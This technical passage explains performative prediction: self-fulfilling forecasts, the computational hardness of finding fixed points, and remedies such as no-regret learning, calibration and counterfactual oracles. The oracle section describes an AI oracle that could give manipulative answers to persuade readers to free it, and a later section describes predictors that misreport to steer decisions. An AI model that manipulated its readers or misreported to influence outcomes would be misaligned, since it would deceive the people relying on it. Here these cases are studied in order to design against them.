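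The proof also gives a bound that needs no unproved assumption. Retraining once on the data that x brings about returns g(x), from which one can calculate T(x), so each retraining gives the same information as one evaluation of T. The 1989 bound then implies that any method that learns only by retraining needs a number of rounds exponential in d. This lower bound covers plain repeated retraining and holds even if ε is a constant.

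The equation for the gap also shows that this result is less alarming than it sounds, because with λ = 0.01 no forecast is off by more than one percentage point on any question. Any forecast a newspaper printed would be nearly right. Prices in the laboratory markets with positive feedback were "almost self-fulfilling" in the same way. Only the last fraction of a percentage point is hard to remove. Anagnostides and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off that problems that are hard even for a crude ε need a ρ above 1 by a fixed amount. Other algorithms work at ρ = 1 and slightly above it, if ε is large enough compared with ρ − 1.

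### Why clipping makes simple responses hard

The hardness result holds even for very simple feedback, where the loss is the squared error and the response is *affine*, meaning that each outcome is a weighted sum of the forecasts plus a constant, as in the two-bank equations. In this case Anagnostides and colleagues prove hardness for values of ρ up to about 1 + 68ε.

This is surprising, because linear equations are easy to solve. The difficulty comes from the edges of the cube. In the construction, the weighted sum can fall below 0 or rise above 1, and the best available forecast is then exactly 0 or 1. The formula for the steep concert road also gave values above 100%, which had to be capped.

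A fixed point is easy to compute when the response is affine and stays inside the cube. The fixed point must satisfy a set of linear equations, with every probability between 0 and 1. This is a *linear programme*, which computers can solve efficiently even with thousands of unknowns, and Brouwer's theorem guarantees a solution. The problem stays easy even when ρ is large. Suppose there are 25 banks, and the chance of a run at each equals the forecast for the first. The Lipschitz constant, measured by straight-line distance, is 5, yet any forecast that gives all 25 banks the same probability is a fixed point.

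Each forecast in the solution is either clipped to 0, clipped to 1 or somewhere in between. Someone who knew which case applied to each question could solve the remaining equations at once. But d questions have 3^d possible combinations, which is about 3.5 billion for 20 questions and 5 × 10^47 for 100.

Clipping also lets a network of forecasts carry out logic, whereas without it the network could only add and subtract. The standard tool for proving PPAD-hardness is the *generalised circuit*, which *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) defines as a network of values between 0 and 1, where each value depends on at most two others through a simple gate. An addition gate gives a + b, capped at 1. A subtraction gate gives a − b, or 0 if that is negative. When a and b are each 0 or 1, the addition gate computes a logical "or", and the subtraction gate gives 1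 only if a is 1 and b is 0. A large enough network of these gates can imitate any computer circuit. If depositors at many banks reacted in these ways to each other's forecasts, the self-consistent forecasts could encode the answer to an end-of-the-line problem.

Two developments in 2026 concern how much inaccuracy these circuits can tolerate and still be hard:

- Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos (2026), in *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits*, proved that satisfying every gate to within ε is PPAD-complete, meaning PPAD-hard and itself in PPAD, for every constant ε below one sixth. From one sixth upwards it is easy. In terms of forecasts, an allowance of 16 percentage points at every bank would not always be enough to make the search efficient.
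- OpenAI announced a proof of the *PCP-for-PPAD* conjecture, according to *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026). Under this conjecture, the problem remains hard for some fixed error even if a fixed fraction of the gates may fail completely. A newspaper then couldn't always make the search easy by giving up on a few of its banks, though the fraction that the conjecture allows may be very small.

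### A world that contains the predictor

So far the predictor has been able to calculate f, but that may be impossible if the world it predicts contains its own program. Suppose the bank's treasurer runs the same forecasting software as the newspaper and moves money according to its output. To predict the bank, the software has to predict the treasurer's actions, which depend on the software's output. So it has to either simulate itself without end or stop at a cruder copy of itself, whose default assumption shapes the answer, as in the previous section.

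A faster computer would not solve this problem. A program could query a predictor about whether the program will output 1, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no, so either answer would be wrong. Alan Turing used a program of this kind in 1936 to show that no program can always determine whether another will ever finish.

In 2015 Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed a solution, the *reflective oracle*. This is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability above q?" The programs may use random numbers and consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above q and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly q, it may answer at random, with any odds.

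The contrarian program now queries the oracle about whether its own output will be 1 with probability above one half. If the oracle answers "yes" with probability r, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − r. Any r above one half would make "no" the only correct answer, and any r below it would make "yes" the only correct one. If r is exactly one half, the program outputs 1 half the time, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) notes that every reflective oracle must answer this query with a fair coin toss.

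The 2015 proof used a fixed-point theorem, so it showed that such oracles exist but not how to build one. Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein then gave a construction in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). Their oracle is *limit-computable*, meaning a program can print an endless series of estimates that converge on the oracle's true odds. But nobody can tell from the estimates so far how close they are. The 2025 paper extended this to programs that output more than two symbols.

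No reflective oracle is fully computable. If an ordinary program could calculate the oracle's odds, the contrarian could use that program to find r instead of asking the oracle a question and getting a random answer. It could then output 0 if r was at least one half and 1 otherwise. Its output would be certain, so no tie would justify a random answer, and the oracle would be wrong again.

These results concern programs that may run for any length of time. If the world contained only finitely many programs, all certain to finish, the oracle would be a finite list of probabilities, and finding them would be another fixed-point problem in a cube. A real predictor that shares its world with copies of itself is in this finite case. It faces the difficulties described in the previous sections, and it must also keep its coin tosses unpredictable to the programs it is predicting.

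### Hard cases and typical ones

This hardness does not protect the depositors in the original example, because computing one influential forecast about one event takes only about 20 evaluations. Even three linked forecasts are manageable. The problem can become hard when a predictor must make many linked forecasts consistent at once, but the theorems concern worst-case public reactions. Nobody has shown that real depositors react in ways that encode long hidden paths.

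Herbert Scarf published the first practical method for finding fixed points in the 1960s. According to *Exponential lower bounds for finding Brouwer fixed points*, a conference version of the 1989 result, he conjectured that the method's running time would typically grow only as a power of the number of variables.

*Smoothed analysis* is one way to test such hopes. An adversary picks the hardest response function it can, and the analyst perturbs it slightly at random and calculates the average running time over the perturbations. Attias and colleagues study a method that covers the space of forecasts with large balls and evaluates f at the centre of each. If the gap there is too large to close anywhere within the ball, the method discards the ball. Otherwise it splits the ball into smaller ones and repeats. In the worst case, huge numbers of balls survive for many rounds because they contain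 forecasts that are almost fixed points, but random perturbations make such forecasts rare.

The expected time is then proportional to log(1/ε) multiplied by a factor exponential in d, whereas the worst-case time is (1/ε) raised to a power proportional to d. Suppose a newspaper forecasting for ten banks wants to go from a precision of one percentage point to one millionth. This takes 10^36 times as long in the worst case, with an exponent of d − 1, but only about three times as long in the smoothed case. Attias and colleagues show that the exponential dependence on d, the number of questions, is unavoidable for methods that can only evaluate f, even after the perturbation. Finding a Nash equilibrium also remains PPAD-hard after small random changes to the players' payoffs. The guarantee weakens if the perturbations are tiny, or if the public bears out almost any forecast, because near misses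 are then common.

For smooth problems of moderate size, people often use *homotopy* methods. These start with a simple response function whose fixed point is known and gradually change it into the real response function, following the fixed point as it moves. Attias and colleagues give the first explicit limit on the running time of such a method for general smooth functions, which is again exponential in d. The starting function and the path, not the scoring rule, determine which fixed point the method reaches.

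Special structure can help much more than random noise. Suppose panic is contagious, so a higher forecast for any bank never makes a run less likely at any other. If the newspaper prints whole percentages, it can start by forecasting 0% for every bank, then repeatedly print the rounded probabilities that result from its last forecasts. No forecast falls, and at least one rises by a point or more in each round until the list settles. A list of ten banks therefore settles within 1,000 rounds, whereas a general method might need 10^18 evaluations. The result is also the lowest self-consistent list, which is the best one for depositors. Starting at 100% instead leads to the highest.

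Batziou and colleagues study the same kind of response function when forecasts can have any number of digits, so climbing one step at a time could take exponentially long. They proved in November 2026 that, if certain cryptographic assumptions hold, no method is efficient in general. Contagion therefore makes the problem easy at the precision newspaper readers need, but probably not at every precision.

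A predictor that ignored fixed points and maximised its score could also face a hard search. Anagnostides and colleagues consider *strategic classification*, where people alter their data to get a better decision, as loan applicants might. Finding the classifier that is most accurate after people have reacted to it is NP-hard, which is generally thought to be worse than PPAD-hard. They prove that it can be hard even to find a classifier that can't be improved by changing a single label. Such a classifier always exists, because a predictor that keeps making improvements must eventually run out of them, but reaching that point can take exponentially many steps.

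## Approximate and randomised substitutes

When no self-consistent forecast exists, or none can be found, a forecaster can use one that is slightly wrong, or choose at random among several so that the errors cancel over time. Both substitutes are much easier to find than an exact fixed point, but their guarantees are weaker than they may seem.

### A small gap can hide a long distance

An *approximate fixed point* is a forecast p that differs from f(p) by at most a small chosen number ε. A small gap matters little to depositors who only want to know how likely a run is today. But the forecast may still be far from any true fixed point, which matters to a regulator who wants to know where retraining will end up.

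When L is below 1, the triangle inequality limits this distance, as it did for the score-maximising forecast:

distance to the fixed point ≤ gap / (1 − L)

With L = 0.99, a forecast with a gap of one percentage point could be up to 100 points from the fixed point, which is the whole range of possible forecasts. For example, if f(p) = 0.01 + 0.99p, a forecast of 0% leads to a probability of 1%, but the only fixed point is 100%.

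For the bank, L is about 1.25 and the formula doesn't apply. The gap is at most 5.4 points for every forecast from 3% to 100%, so a newspaper that tolerated gaps of that size could print any forecast in that range. Even a tolerance of one point would allow any forecast from about 56% to 65%, because the graph of f is close to the diagonal there.

### Methods for feedback near the threshold

Repeated retraining still converges as the feedback strength ρ approaches 1, but the number of rounds it needs grows roughly as 1/(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.99, it can take 69 rounds to halve the distance to the fixed point. At ρ = 1, retraining can fail altogether. Suppose the chance of a jam on the concert road is 1 − p when the forecast is p, so the only fixed point is 50%. A system that starts at 80% and retrains every night will alternate between 80% and 20% without ever reaching 50%.

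*Halpern iteration* (1967) fixes this by blending each new result with the first forecast. The weight on the first forecast is one half, then a third, then a quarter, and so on. Starting from 80%, the announcements are 50%, 60%, 50%, 56%, 50% and 54.3%, and the swings keep shrinking. According to *Minimax-optimal Halpern iterations for Lipschitz maps* (2026), the gap after n rounds at L = 1 is at most twice the starting distance from the fixed point, divided by n + 1. In the road example, the gap equals this bound every second night.

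The number of questions affects the limit only through the starting distance, which is at most √10 for ten banks. If L is at most 1 in straight-line distance, about 630 rounds are therefore enough to bring ten linked forecasts within one percentage point of their results. Without that condition, a general method might need 10^18 evaluations. *Provable Parameter-Free Fixed-Point Algorithms with Linear Convergence Rates* (2026) notes that no method can improve on Halpern's rate in the worst case. Moving part of the way to each new result, which worked for the steep concert road example earlier, can be much slower when there are many questions. Its gap after n rounds may shrink only as 1/√n, so a tenfold improvement can take 100 times as many rounds.

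Diakonikolas (2025), in *Pushing the Complexity Boundaries of Fixed-Point Equations*, gets slightly past L = 1 by keeping the weight on the first forecast constant:

new p = λ × (first p) + (1 − λ) × f(p)

Because the first forecast keeps a fixed weight λ in every update, the sequence usually settles somewhere other than a fixed point. At the point p where it settles, p − f(p) equals λ times the difference between the first forecast and f(p). If no two forecasts are more than D apart, this gap is at most λD, so setting λ = ε/D keeps it within ε. The blended rule also has a Lipschitz constant of at most (1 − λ)L, where L is the Lipschitz constant of f. Banach's theorem guarantees that the sequence settles if (1 − λ)L is below 1, which allows L to be slightly above 1. With D = 1 and a tolerance of one percentage point, the method works for L up to about 1.01.

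Suppose that announcing a chance p of a jam makes the actual chance 0.5 − 1.005(p − 0.5). Under plain retraining, the announcements swing a little wider every night. With λ = 0.01 and a start at 80%, they settle at about 50.15%, and the gap between the announced and actual chance stays below one percentage point after about 900 nights. Bisection would find the fixed point in a few steps, so the method is only worth using when many questions are linked.

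Diakonikolas also gives a version that lowers λ gradually and doesn't need to know L. When L is above 1, it can guarantee a gap at most slightly larger than (L − 1)D. If L is 1.05, measured by the largest change in any one forecast, this bound is just over five percentage points per bank, however many banks there are. Diakonikolas also proves that about 1/ε rounds are enough even if the public stretches differences between forecasts by up to 40%, as long as the stretching shrinks in proportion to the gaps. The bank-run function fails this condition because it stretches differences by 22.5% at the 60% fixed point, where the gap is zero.

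Anagnostides and colleagues adapt the *ellipsoid method*, which encloses the possible solutions in a many-dimensional oval and cuts part of it away with each evaluation. It is much faster at high precision but tolerates less feedback. The table compares the methods for a target gap of ε, leaving out constants.

| Method | Highest ρ | Growth in the number of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated retraining | below 1 | log(1/ε) / (1 − ρ) |
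| Halpern iteration | 1 | 1/ε |
| Halpern with a constant weight | about 1 + ε/D | slightly faster than 1/ε |
| Ellipsoid method | about 1 + ε⁴ | a fixed power of d and log(1/ε) |

For a gap of one percentage point, ε⁴ is one hundred-millionth, so the ellipsoid method works for almost no values of ρ above 1. It handles small gaps better than Halpern iteration, because tightening the gap from one percentage point to one millionth only triples log(1/ε) but multiplies the number of rounds Halpern iteration needs by 10,000. Neither method can be extended to much larger values of ρ, since the problem becomes PPAD-hard once ρ exceeds 1 by a suitable multiple of ε.

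### Choosing a model at random

None of these methods helps when no fixed point exists, as in the threshold example, where the outcome is 0 if the model predicts more than one half and 1 otherwise. Farina and Perdomo instead let the developer choose at random among several models. Write R(θ, θ′) for the expected loss of model θ′ on the data that model θ brings about. A random mixture of models is *stable to within ε* if, for every single model θ′,

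average of R(θ, θ) ≤ average of R(θ, θ′) + ε

where both averages are over the models θ in the mixture. In words, no single model would have done better by more than ε on the data that the mixture produced.

Not every mixture passes this test. In the threshold example, a model that predicts 0 gets an outcome of 1, and a model that predicts 1 gets an outcome of 0, so an even mix of the two has a squared loss of 1. A fixed prediction of 0.5 would have had a loss of only 0.25 on the same outcomes, so the mix is far from stable.

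An even mix of 0.5 and 0.51 does much better. A prediction of 0.5 leads to an outcome of 1 and a loss of 0.25, while a prediction of 0.51 leads to an outcome of 0 and a loss of 0.2601, so the average loss is 0.25505. The outcomes are again half 0 and half 1, so the best fixed prediction still has a loss of 0.25, and the mixture is stable to within 0.00505.

Replacing 0.51 with 0.501 reduces the shortfall to about 0.0005. The shortfall cannot reach zero, because exact stability would need half of the predictions to be above 0.5, and each of those has a loss above 0.25. Farina and Perdomo prove the same for a closely related example, so in general only approximate stability can be guaranteed.

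### Why learners with no regret are stable

A developer can use a *no-regret* algorithm to find such mixtures without knowing how the public reacts. *Regret* is the learner's total loss over T rounds minus the total loss of the best single model chosen in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm keeps regret growing more slowly than T, so regret per round goes to zero. This must hold for any sequence of outcomes, even if an opponent picks each outcome after seeing the learner's model.

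Farina and Perdomo prove that an even mixture of all the models that such an algorithm deploys is stable, on average over the random outcomes, to within its regret per round. The proof takes four steps:

1. Deploy the models θ₁, …, θ_T in turn, and record one outcome drawn from the data that each of them brings about.
2. Pick any rival model θ′. The mixture's shortfall against it is the average over the rounds of R(θₜ, θₜ) − R(θₜ, θ′).
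3. Replace each expected difference with the difference in loss on the recorded outcome. The average of these is at most the regret per round, by the definition of regret.
4. The error from this replacement is zero on average. The algorithm has fixed each model before its outcome occurs, so good and bad luck are equally balanced, as in a series of fair bets.

The proof does not use the response function. It holds whether the public reacts smoothly, abruptly or perversely, because the regret guarantee already covers an opponent who reacts to every model in the worst possible way.

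Ordinary gradient descent is a no-regret algorithm when the loss is convex. The shortfall then shrinks as 1/√T, or roughly as 1/T if the loss is strongly convex. For a forecast of a single number between 0 and 1 under squared loss, the shortfall is at most (1 + ln T)/T, which is below 0.008 after 1,000 rounds.

Retraining also qualifies for strongly convex losses if each new model learns from all past outcomes, not just the latest. In the threshold example, each prediction is then the average of all past outcomes. Starting from 0, the predictions are 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.57, and they continue to approach one half. After 100 rounds, an even mix of all the models is stable to within about 0.025. If each model learns from only the latest outcome, which alternates between 0 and 1, the mix is stable only to within 0.75.

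The result extends to several forecasters who influence the same events. Earlier results held only if the forecasters' combined feedback strength, the square root of the sum of their squared individual strengths, was below 1. Four newspapers with a strength of 0.5 each fail this condition because their combined strength is exactly 1. Farina and Perdomo's result holds without this condition if every forecaster uses a no-regret algorithm.

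They also cover depositors who remember last week's queue, which the basic theory leaves out. But in that case the guarantee compares the deployed models with a rival model on the history that actually occurred. It doesn't show how depositors would have behaved if the newspaper had used the rival from the start.

The convexity assumption is harder to drop. Farina and Perdomo give a case in which the outcome always equals the prediction and the loss is 1 minus the squared difference between them. Every model then has the highest possible loss on the outcomes it produces. For any mixture of models, some single model would have a loss at least 0.25 lower on the outcomes the mixture produces. A neural network's loss isn't convex in its parameters, so the theorem doesn't cover the models that developers use most.

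### Fewer deployments

A developer who follows this recipe may have to deploy thousands of models, and each deployment takes time. A large social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but be able to deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. In September 2026, Farina and Perdomo showed that d log(1/ε) deployments are enough for a model with d parameters, up to further logarithmic factors.

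The method keeps a region of candidate models and deploys one near its middle. It then measures the slope of the loss on the resulting data, treating those data as fixed, as a stop-gradient does, and uses the slope to decide which side of the region to cut away. Once the region is small enough, the method stops deploying models and calculates how often to use each model it has tried.

Such a mixture exists because of the *minimax theorem* from game theory. If a rival had to name a model first, the developer could tie by deploying the same one. The theorem implies that the order of moves doesn't matter when the loss is convex and the developer may randomise, so some mixture comes as close as desired to tying with every rival at once.

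With 20 parameters and ε = 0.0001, d log(1/ε) is about 184, while the general guarantee for gradient descent would require on the order of 100 million deployments. Even 184 deployments would take several years at a few dozen a year. Farina and Perdomo also prove that for high precision no method can do much better in the worst case. The saving disappears for a model with billions of parameters, because the number of deployments grows in proportion to d.

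### From a mixture back to one model

If a school uses a randomised mixture of models, two identical pupils could get different forecasts, and only one of them might get extra help. When ρ is at most 1, Farina and Perdomo avoid this by averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture, which gives a single model that is stable to within the same ε. This is the first method to find stable models at exactly ρ = 1 from a limited amount of data. Anagnostides and colleagues had assumed that the developer could calculate the result of each retraining exactly.

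The averaging works only for mixtures that pass a slightly stricter test, as those from the new method do. Farina and Perdomo use an example that shows why the ordinary test isn't enough. Suppose a newspaper forecasts the share of depositors who will withdraw, and the actual share is always two thirds of the forecast. The only fixed point is 0%, and retraining converges to it quickly. Now suppose the newspaper prints 0% on a quarter of mornings and 100% on the rest. The actual shares are 0% and 67%, and the average squared error is 1/12. The best fixed forecast for those mornings is 50%, which has the same error, so the mixture is exactly stable. But its average forecast, 75%, leads to an actual share of 50%, so neither the mixture nor its average is close to the fixed point.

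The stricter test uses the slope of the loss instead of the loss. On the mornings when the paper prints 100%, the slope shows that a lower forecast would have been better. On the other mornings, the slope is zero. The average slope therefore still points towards a lower forecast, so the mixture fails the test.

Even a model from a stricter mixture can be far from the fixed point. Stability limits the excess loss, which for a single forecast under squared loss is the squared gap. An ε of 0.0001 therefore limits the gap to one percentage point. If ρ is 0.9, the forecast can still be ten points from the fixed point, and at ρ = 1 the distance has no useful limit.

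### Calibration under influence

Another substitute is to ask only that forecasts match outcomes on average. Statisticians call a forecaster *calibrated* if, among all the occasions on which the forecast was 30%, the event happened 30% of the time, and likewise for every other forecast. Perdomo studies a more flexible version called *multicalibration*. It uses a collection of tests, each of which is a function c(x, p) of the known facts x about a case and the forecast p. The forecaster passes if, for every test,

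the average of c(x, p) × (outcome − p) is between −ε and ε

A test that always equals 1 checks only that the average forecast matches the average outcome, the standard used in Simon (1954) and Grunberg and Modigliani (1954). A test that equals 1 for small banks and 0 for large ones checks the forecasts for small banks separately.

Perdomo's method resembles the one for stable mixtures. The forecaster runs an algorithm that keeps its test errors small for any sequence of outcomes, then picks at random one of the forecasting rules it used along the way. The forecasts may influence outcomes in any way, as long as they don't change the facts x. The number of forecasts needed depends on the number of tests. For 100 tests, one of Perdomo's formulas guarantees an error of at most about two percentage points after a million forecasts, with 95% confidence.

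Passing enough tests also makes forecasts stable. Perdomo proves that, for yes-or-no outcomes and squared-error loss, a forecaster who passes a suitable set of tests to within ε has a loss within 2ε of the best rival model's on the same data. This is another way to get stable randomised forecasts when the public's reaction has jumps.

### Forecasting by correcting the record

*Defensive forecasting*, which Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer proposed in 2005, provides algorithms that pass such tests. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes the method as bookkeeping, because the forecaster only corrects past errors and needs no theory of the future.

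The simplest version aims only to match the average outcome. Let S be the total of all past outcomes minus the total of all past forecasts, with outcomes recorded as 0 or 1. If S is positive, past forecasts were too low, so the forecaster says 100%. Otherwise the forecaster says 0%. When the next outcome y arrives after a forecast of p, the square of the total becomes

S² + 2S(y − p) + (y − p)²

The middle term is never positive, whatever the outcome. If S is positive, p is 1, so y − p is at most zero. Otherwise p is 0, so y − p is at least zero. The last term is at most 1, so after T rounds the square of the total is at most T, and the average error is at most 1/√T. Perdomo and Recht show that this rule amounts to repeating the previous outcome, which tightens the bound on the average error to 1/T.

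In the threshold example, this forecaster forecasts 0% and the event happens, then forecasts 100% and it doesn't, and so on. Every forecast is as wrong as it can be, but the average forecast is 50% and the event happens half the time. At the bank, the forecast is 100% after a run and 0% after a quiet day. A forecast of 100% makes a run 94.6% likely and a forecast of 0% makes it 8.1% likely, so runs come in streaks of about 18 mornings and quiet days in streaks of about 12. Over the years, runs happen on 60% of mornings and the average forecast is also 60%.

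More tests rule out the worst of this behaviour. The full method builds a function S(p) that adds up past errors, giving more weight to occasions that resemble today's case with a forecast of p. If S(1) is zero or positive, the forecast is 100%, and if S(0) is zero or negative, it is 0%. Otherwise S must be zero somewhere between 0 and 1, and the forecaster finds that point by bisection. The same search finds a fixed point for a single bank, but here it uses the forecaster's own record instead of the public's response function. It therefore stays fast even when each case involves many facts, and it works even if someone chooses each outcome after seeing the forecast.

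### Right on average and still unhelpful

The tests must vary continuously with the forecast, so that S has no jumps. In the threshold example, a forecaster can pass a rich set of such tests only by staying very close to one half almost all the time, sometimes just above and sometimes just below. The record then looks like that of someone forecasting coin tosses. But, as with small training steps, each forecast is off by about 50 percentage points, and a reader who knew the threshold could predict every outcome.

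Perdomo shows that forecasts can pass every test and still be uninformative, even without a threshold. In the earlier example with a slope of 0.6, the constant forecast of 50% is exactly right, but it scored worse than any other forecast and explains none of the variation in the outcomes. An observer who checked the record would find no sign that the forecaster was influencing events.

Calibration and stability also do not protect depositors. Suppose the newspaper tosses a coin each morning and prints either 10% or 90%. Both forecasts are fixed points, so the paper is perfectly calibrated. Its expected squared error is 0.09, while the best single forecast for the same mornings, 50%, would have an error of 0.25. The mixture is therefore stable, but the bank has a run on half of all mornings.

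### Prediction sets at a stable model

Some forecasters report a set of possible outcomes instead of a probability. *Conformal prediction* is a standard way to build sets that contain the true outcome at least, say, 90% of the time. It requires new cases to come from the same process as the data used to set it up, and they don't when a new model changes people's behaviour.

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, ask when the 90% guarantee can hold for the data that a stable model brings about. They measure the model's influence by L, the most that the probability of any event can change per unit of change in the model. If L is 1 or more, no method that learns from a limited amount of data can guarantee 90% coverage for every possible public unless its prediction set contains every outcome.

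The proof uses two kinds of public, one that makes the event very slightly more likely than the forecast and one that makes it very slightly less likely. If the nudge is a tenth of a percentage point, the first public's only fixed point is 99.9% and the second's is 0.1%. A useful set must contain only "yes" at the first fixed point and only "no" at the second. However much data the forecaster has, a small enough nudge makes the two publics almost impossible to tell apart. Under either public, every forecast is very close to the probability it produces, so the difficulty is again in getting close to the fixed point. The theorem is about guarantees that hold for all publics, and a forecaster facing one particular public may do better.

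When L is below 1, the guarantee is possible but needs more data. If two publics' reactions have the same slope L and differ by δ at every forecast, their fixed points differ by δ/(1 − L). To keep the final error the same, the forecaster must measure the public's reaction 1/(1 − L) times as precisely. This takes about 1/(1 − L)² times as much data, or 4 times as much at L = 0.5 and 100 times at L = 0.9.

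Mahrous and Di Pietro tested the approach on real credit data with simulated reactions from borrowers. As the reactions grew stronger, the coverage of prediction sets based on old data fell well below 90%. When they retrained the model several times and then based the sets on fresh data, coverage stayed close to 90%, but the sets became wider.

A lender can avoid the threshold at L = 1 if it stops retraining and calibrates its prediction sets on fresh data from the model already in use. The 90% guarantee then holds for that model whatever L is, as long as borrowers keep reacting in the same way. The guarantee doesn't carry over to a new model, so the lender has to collect fresh data each time it deploys one.

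## Designs that remove the incentive to influence outcomes

Calibration and stability do not remove a predictor's incentive to influence the outcome. A better scoring rule only limits the resulting error, and developers can accidentally undo a stop-gradient. Other designs change the question or the reward so that the predictor gains nothing by influencing the outcome, or gains only when the result is good.

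### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a *counterfactual oracle*, which earns a score only when nobody reads its answer. For the newspaper, the procedure would be:

1. The oracle forecasts the chance of a run.
2. A random device decides whether to erase the forecast, say on one morning in 100.
3. If the device spares the forecast, the staff switch the oracle off with a reward of zero, and only then read the forecast and print it.
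4. If the device erases the forecast, no person ever sees it. An automatic system stores it, waits for the outcome and pays the oracle under a strictly proper scoring rule.

The forecast affects the oracle's reward only on erased mornings. On those mornings it can't influence the depositors, so the chance of a run is a fixed q₀ and the oracle's expected reward is S(p, q₀)/100. This reward doesn't depend on the response function f, and q₀ is the only report that maximizes it. The same reasoning covers worse kinds of manipulation. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume, pessimistically, that some possible answer would persuade readers to set the oracle free. The oracle has no reason to give that answer, because it gets no reward when anyone reads it.

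The main drawback is that this design produces little training data. A daily newspaper that erased one forecast in 100 could score its forecasts on only three or four mornings a year, and its readers would get no forecast on those mornings. The newspaper could get more data from each erasure by covering many questions at once, such as forecasts for every bank in the country. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the erasures happen only inside the world model that the machine uses for planning. Nobody then has to withhold a real forecast, but the forecast's accuracy depends on how well that model represents a world without it.

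Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a prediction was erased before anyone saw it, the company earned between 0 and 25. If it was published, the company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60% of the prediction. The network's error fell to zero on erased predictions but not on published ones. For a company that would have earned 6, the accurate erased prediction is 6, but publishing that prediction raises the profit to 7.8. The self-consistent prediction, which comes true when published, is 10.5.

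A counterfactual oracle therefore predicts what would happen if nobody saw its forecast, but readers may want to know what will happen now that they have seen it. On the concert road, the oracle would announce a 90% chance of a jam, which is the chance if drivers get no warning, and the announcement would cut the chance to 45%. Drivers who took the 90% figure at face value would avoid a road that was more likely than not to be clear. This property is an advantage when the forecast is meant as a warning because, as *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out, people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions.

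An oracle that predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer can't usefully answer some questions. For example, it can learn whether a medical treatment works only if doctors give the treatment even when they haven't seen its answer. Withholding a forecast can also affect people who expect to read it. If depositors are used to a daily forecast on the front page, a missing one may alarm them, and the oracle will then predict that alarm.

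The incentive to influence outcomes can return if someone replaces the erased answer. Suppose the editor responds to an erasure by asking a second oracle and printing its forecast. The first oracle is then scored on a morning when depositors did read a forecast. If the first oracle can predict the second's answer, it is again predicting a world shaped by oracles. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore rule out asking again. They also need an oracle that maximises only its score on the current question, and an automatic scorer that it can't manipulate.

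Their second design limits the oracle to a short list of harmless answers. This guards against dangerous messages, but not against ordinary self-fulfilling forecasts, since 10%, 60% and 90% could all be on the list.

### Forecasts for each possible response

Readers often want to know what will happen if they act on a forecast, which calls for conditional forecasts, one for each possible action. Boeken and colleagues show that the predictor's report cannot change the true conditional probabilities if the forecast affects the outcome only through the readers' action and no hidden factor affects both the action and the outcome. Under these conditions, the forecast makes no further difference to the outcome once the action is known.

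Their example is a forecast of Covid-19 cases. Suppose policymakers order social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many cases is above one half, and that cases always stay low with distancing and always climb without it. No single forecast is right, because a high one triggers distancing, which keeps cases low, and a low one doesn't, so cases climb. But a forecaster who predicts few cases with distancing and many without it is right whichever the policymakers choose.

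Boeken and colleagues also prove that if the condition fails, knowing only which factors influence which is not enough to rule out a pattern of reactions that leaves no correct forecast.

This condition is hard to meet. If the public also reads the Covid forecast and chooses to stay at home, the forecast affects the outcome by a second route. A bank forecast that depends on whether the regulator guarantees deposits has the same flaw if depositors can read it. In Hudson's example, a diner asks how much they would enjoy each of several restaurants. A forecast of a poor meal may lead the diner to order something cheap, which makes the forecast come true. Asking about each dish removes that route but requires many more forecasts.

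### Why a predictor runs down the better action

Conditional forecasts still let a predictor influence the outcome, because readers compare them to choose an action. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm analysed this problem in 2010. In their example, which Boeken and colleagues adapted, the first action succeeds half the time and the second a quarter of the time, and the predictor earns a logarithmic score on its forecast for the action taken.

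If the predictor is honest, the decision-maker takes the first action, and the expected score is

0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 = −0.693

If the predictor claims 20% for the first action and forecasts the second correctly, the decision-maker takes the second, and the expected score is

0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.562

Lying therefore earns the predictor a better score, as it did under the Brier score. Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule avoids this problem when the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best. A designer can avoid it only by dropping one of the result's conditions: letting the decision-maker sometimes take another action, making the score depend on whether the outcome is good, or using more than one predictor.

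### Taking every action some of the time

In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed *decision markets*, in which traders bet on the result of each possible action. The decision-maker takes the action with the best price, and the market cancels all bets on the others. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues show how this can reward a trader for causing a bad decision. In their example, a manager will hire one of two developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. One trader knows that A's real chance is 70% and agrees with the market about B. The trader can earn money only by correcting A's price, and only if the manager hires A. The trader therefore gains by pushing B's price below 70%, so that the manager hires A, the worse developer.

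In Chen and colleagues' remedy, the manager chooses at random, with some chance of hiring each developer, and divides each score by the probability of the choice made. A choice with a 1% probability has its score multiplied by 100, so on average every forecast counts as if someone had tested it.

In Othman and Sandholm's example, honest reports then have an expected total of −1.255, whichever action the decision-maker favours. Claiming 20% for the first action lowers the total to −1.479. The predictor still affects which action is more likely, but gains nothing from doing so.

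Chen and colleagues prove that strict honesty about every action requires some chance of taking every action, which is a serious drawback if one of them is terrible. Making that action rarer raises the multiplier on the payment, so the worst-case payment grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. If the largest payment before scaling is $1,000 and the budget is $50,000, the action needs a probability of at least 2%. The manager must also follow through when the draw selects a worse action, which Chen and colleagues call "simply not credible" because managers prefer to hire faster developers. Hudson notes that in machine learning, very rare actions also require very large amounts of training data. Rare erasures cause the same problem for a counterfactual oracle.

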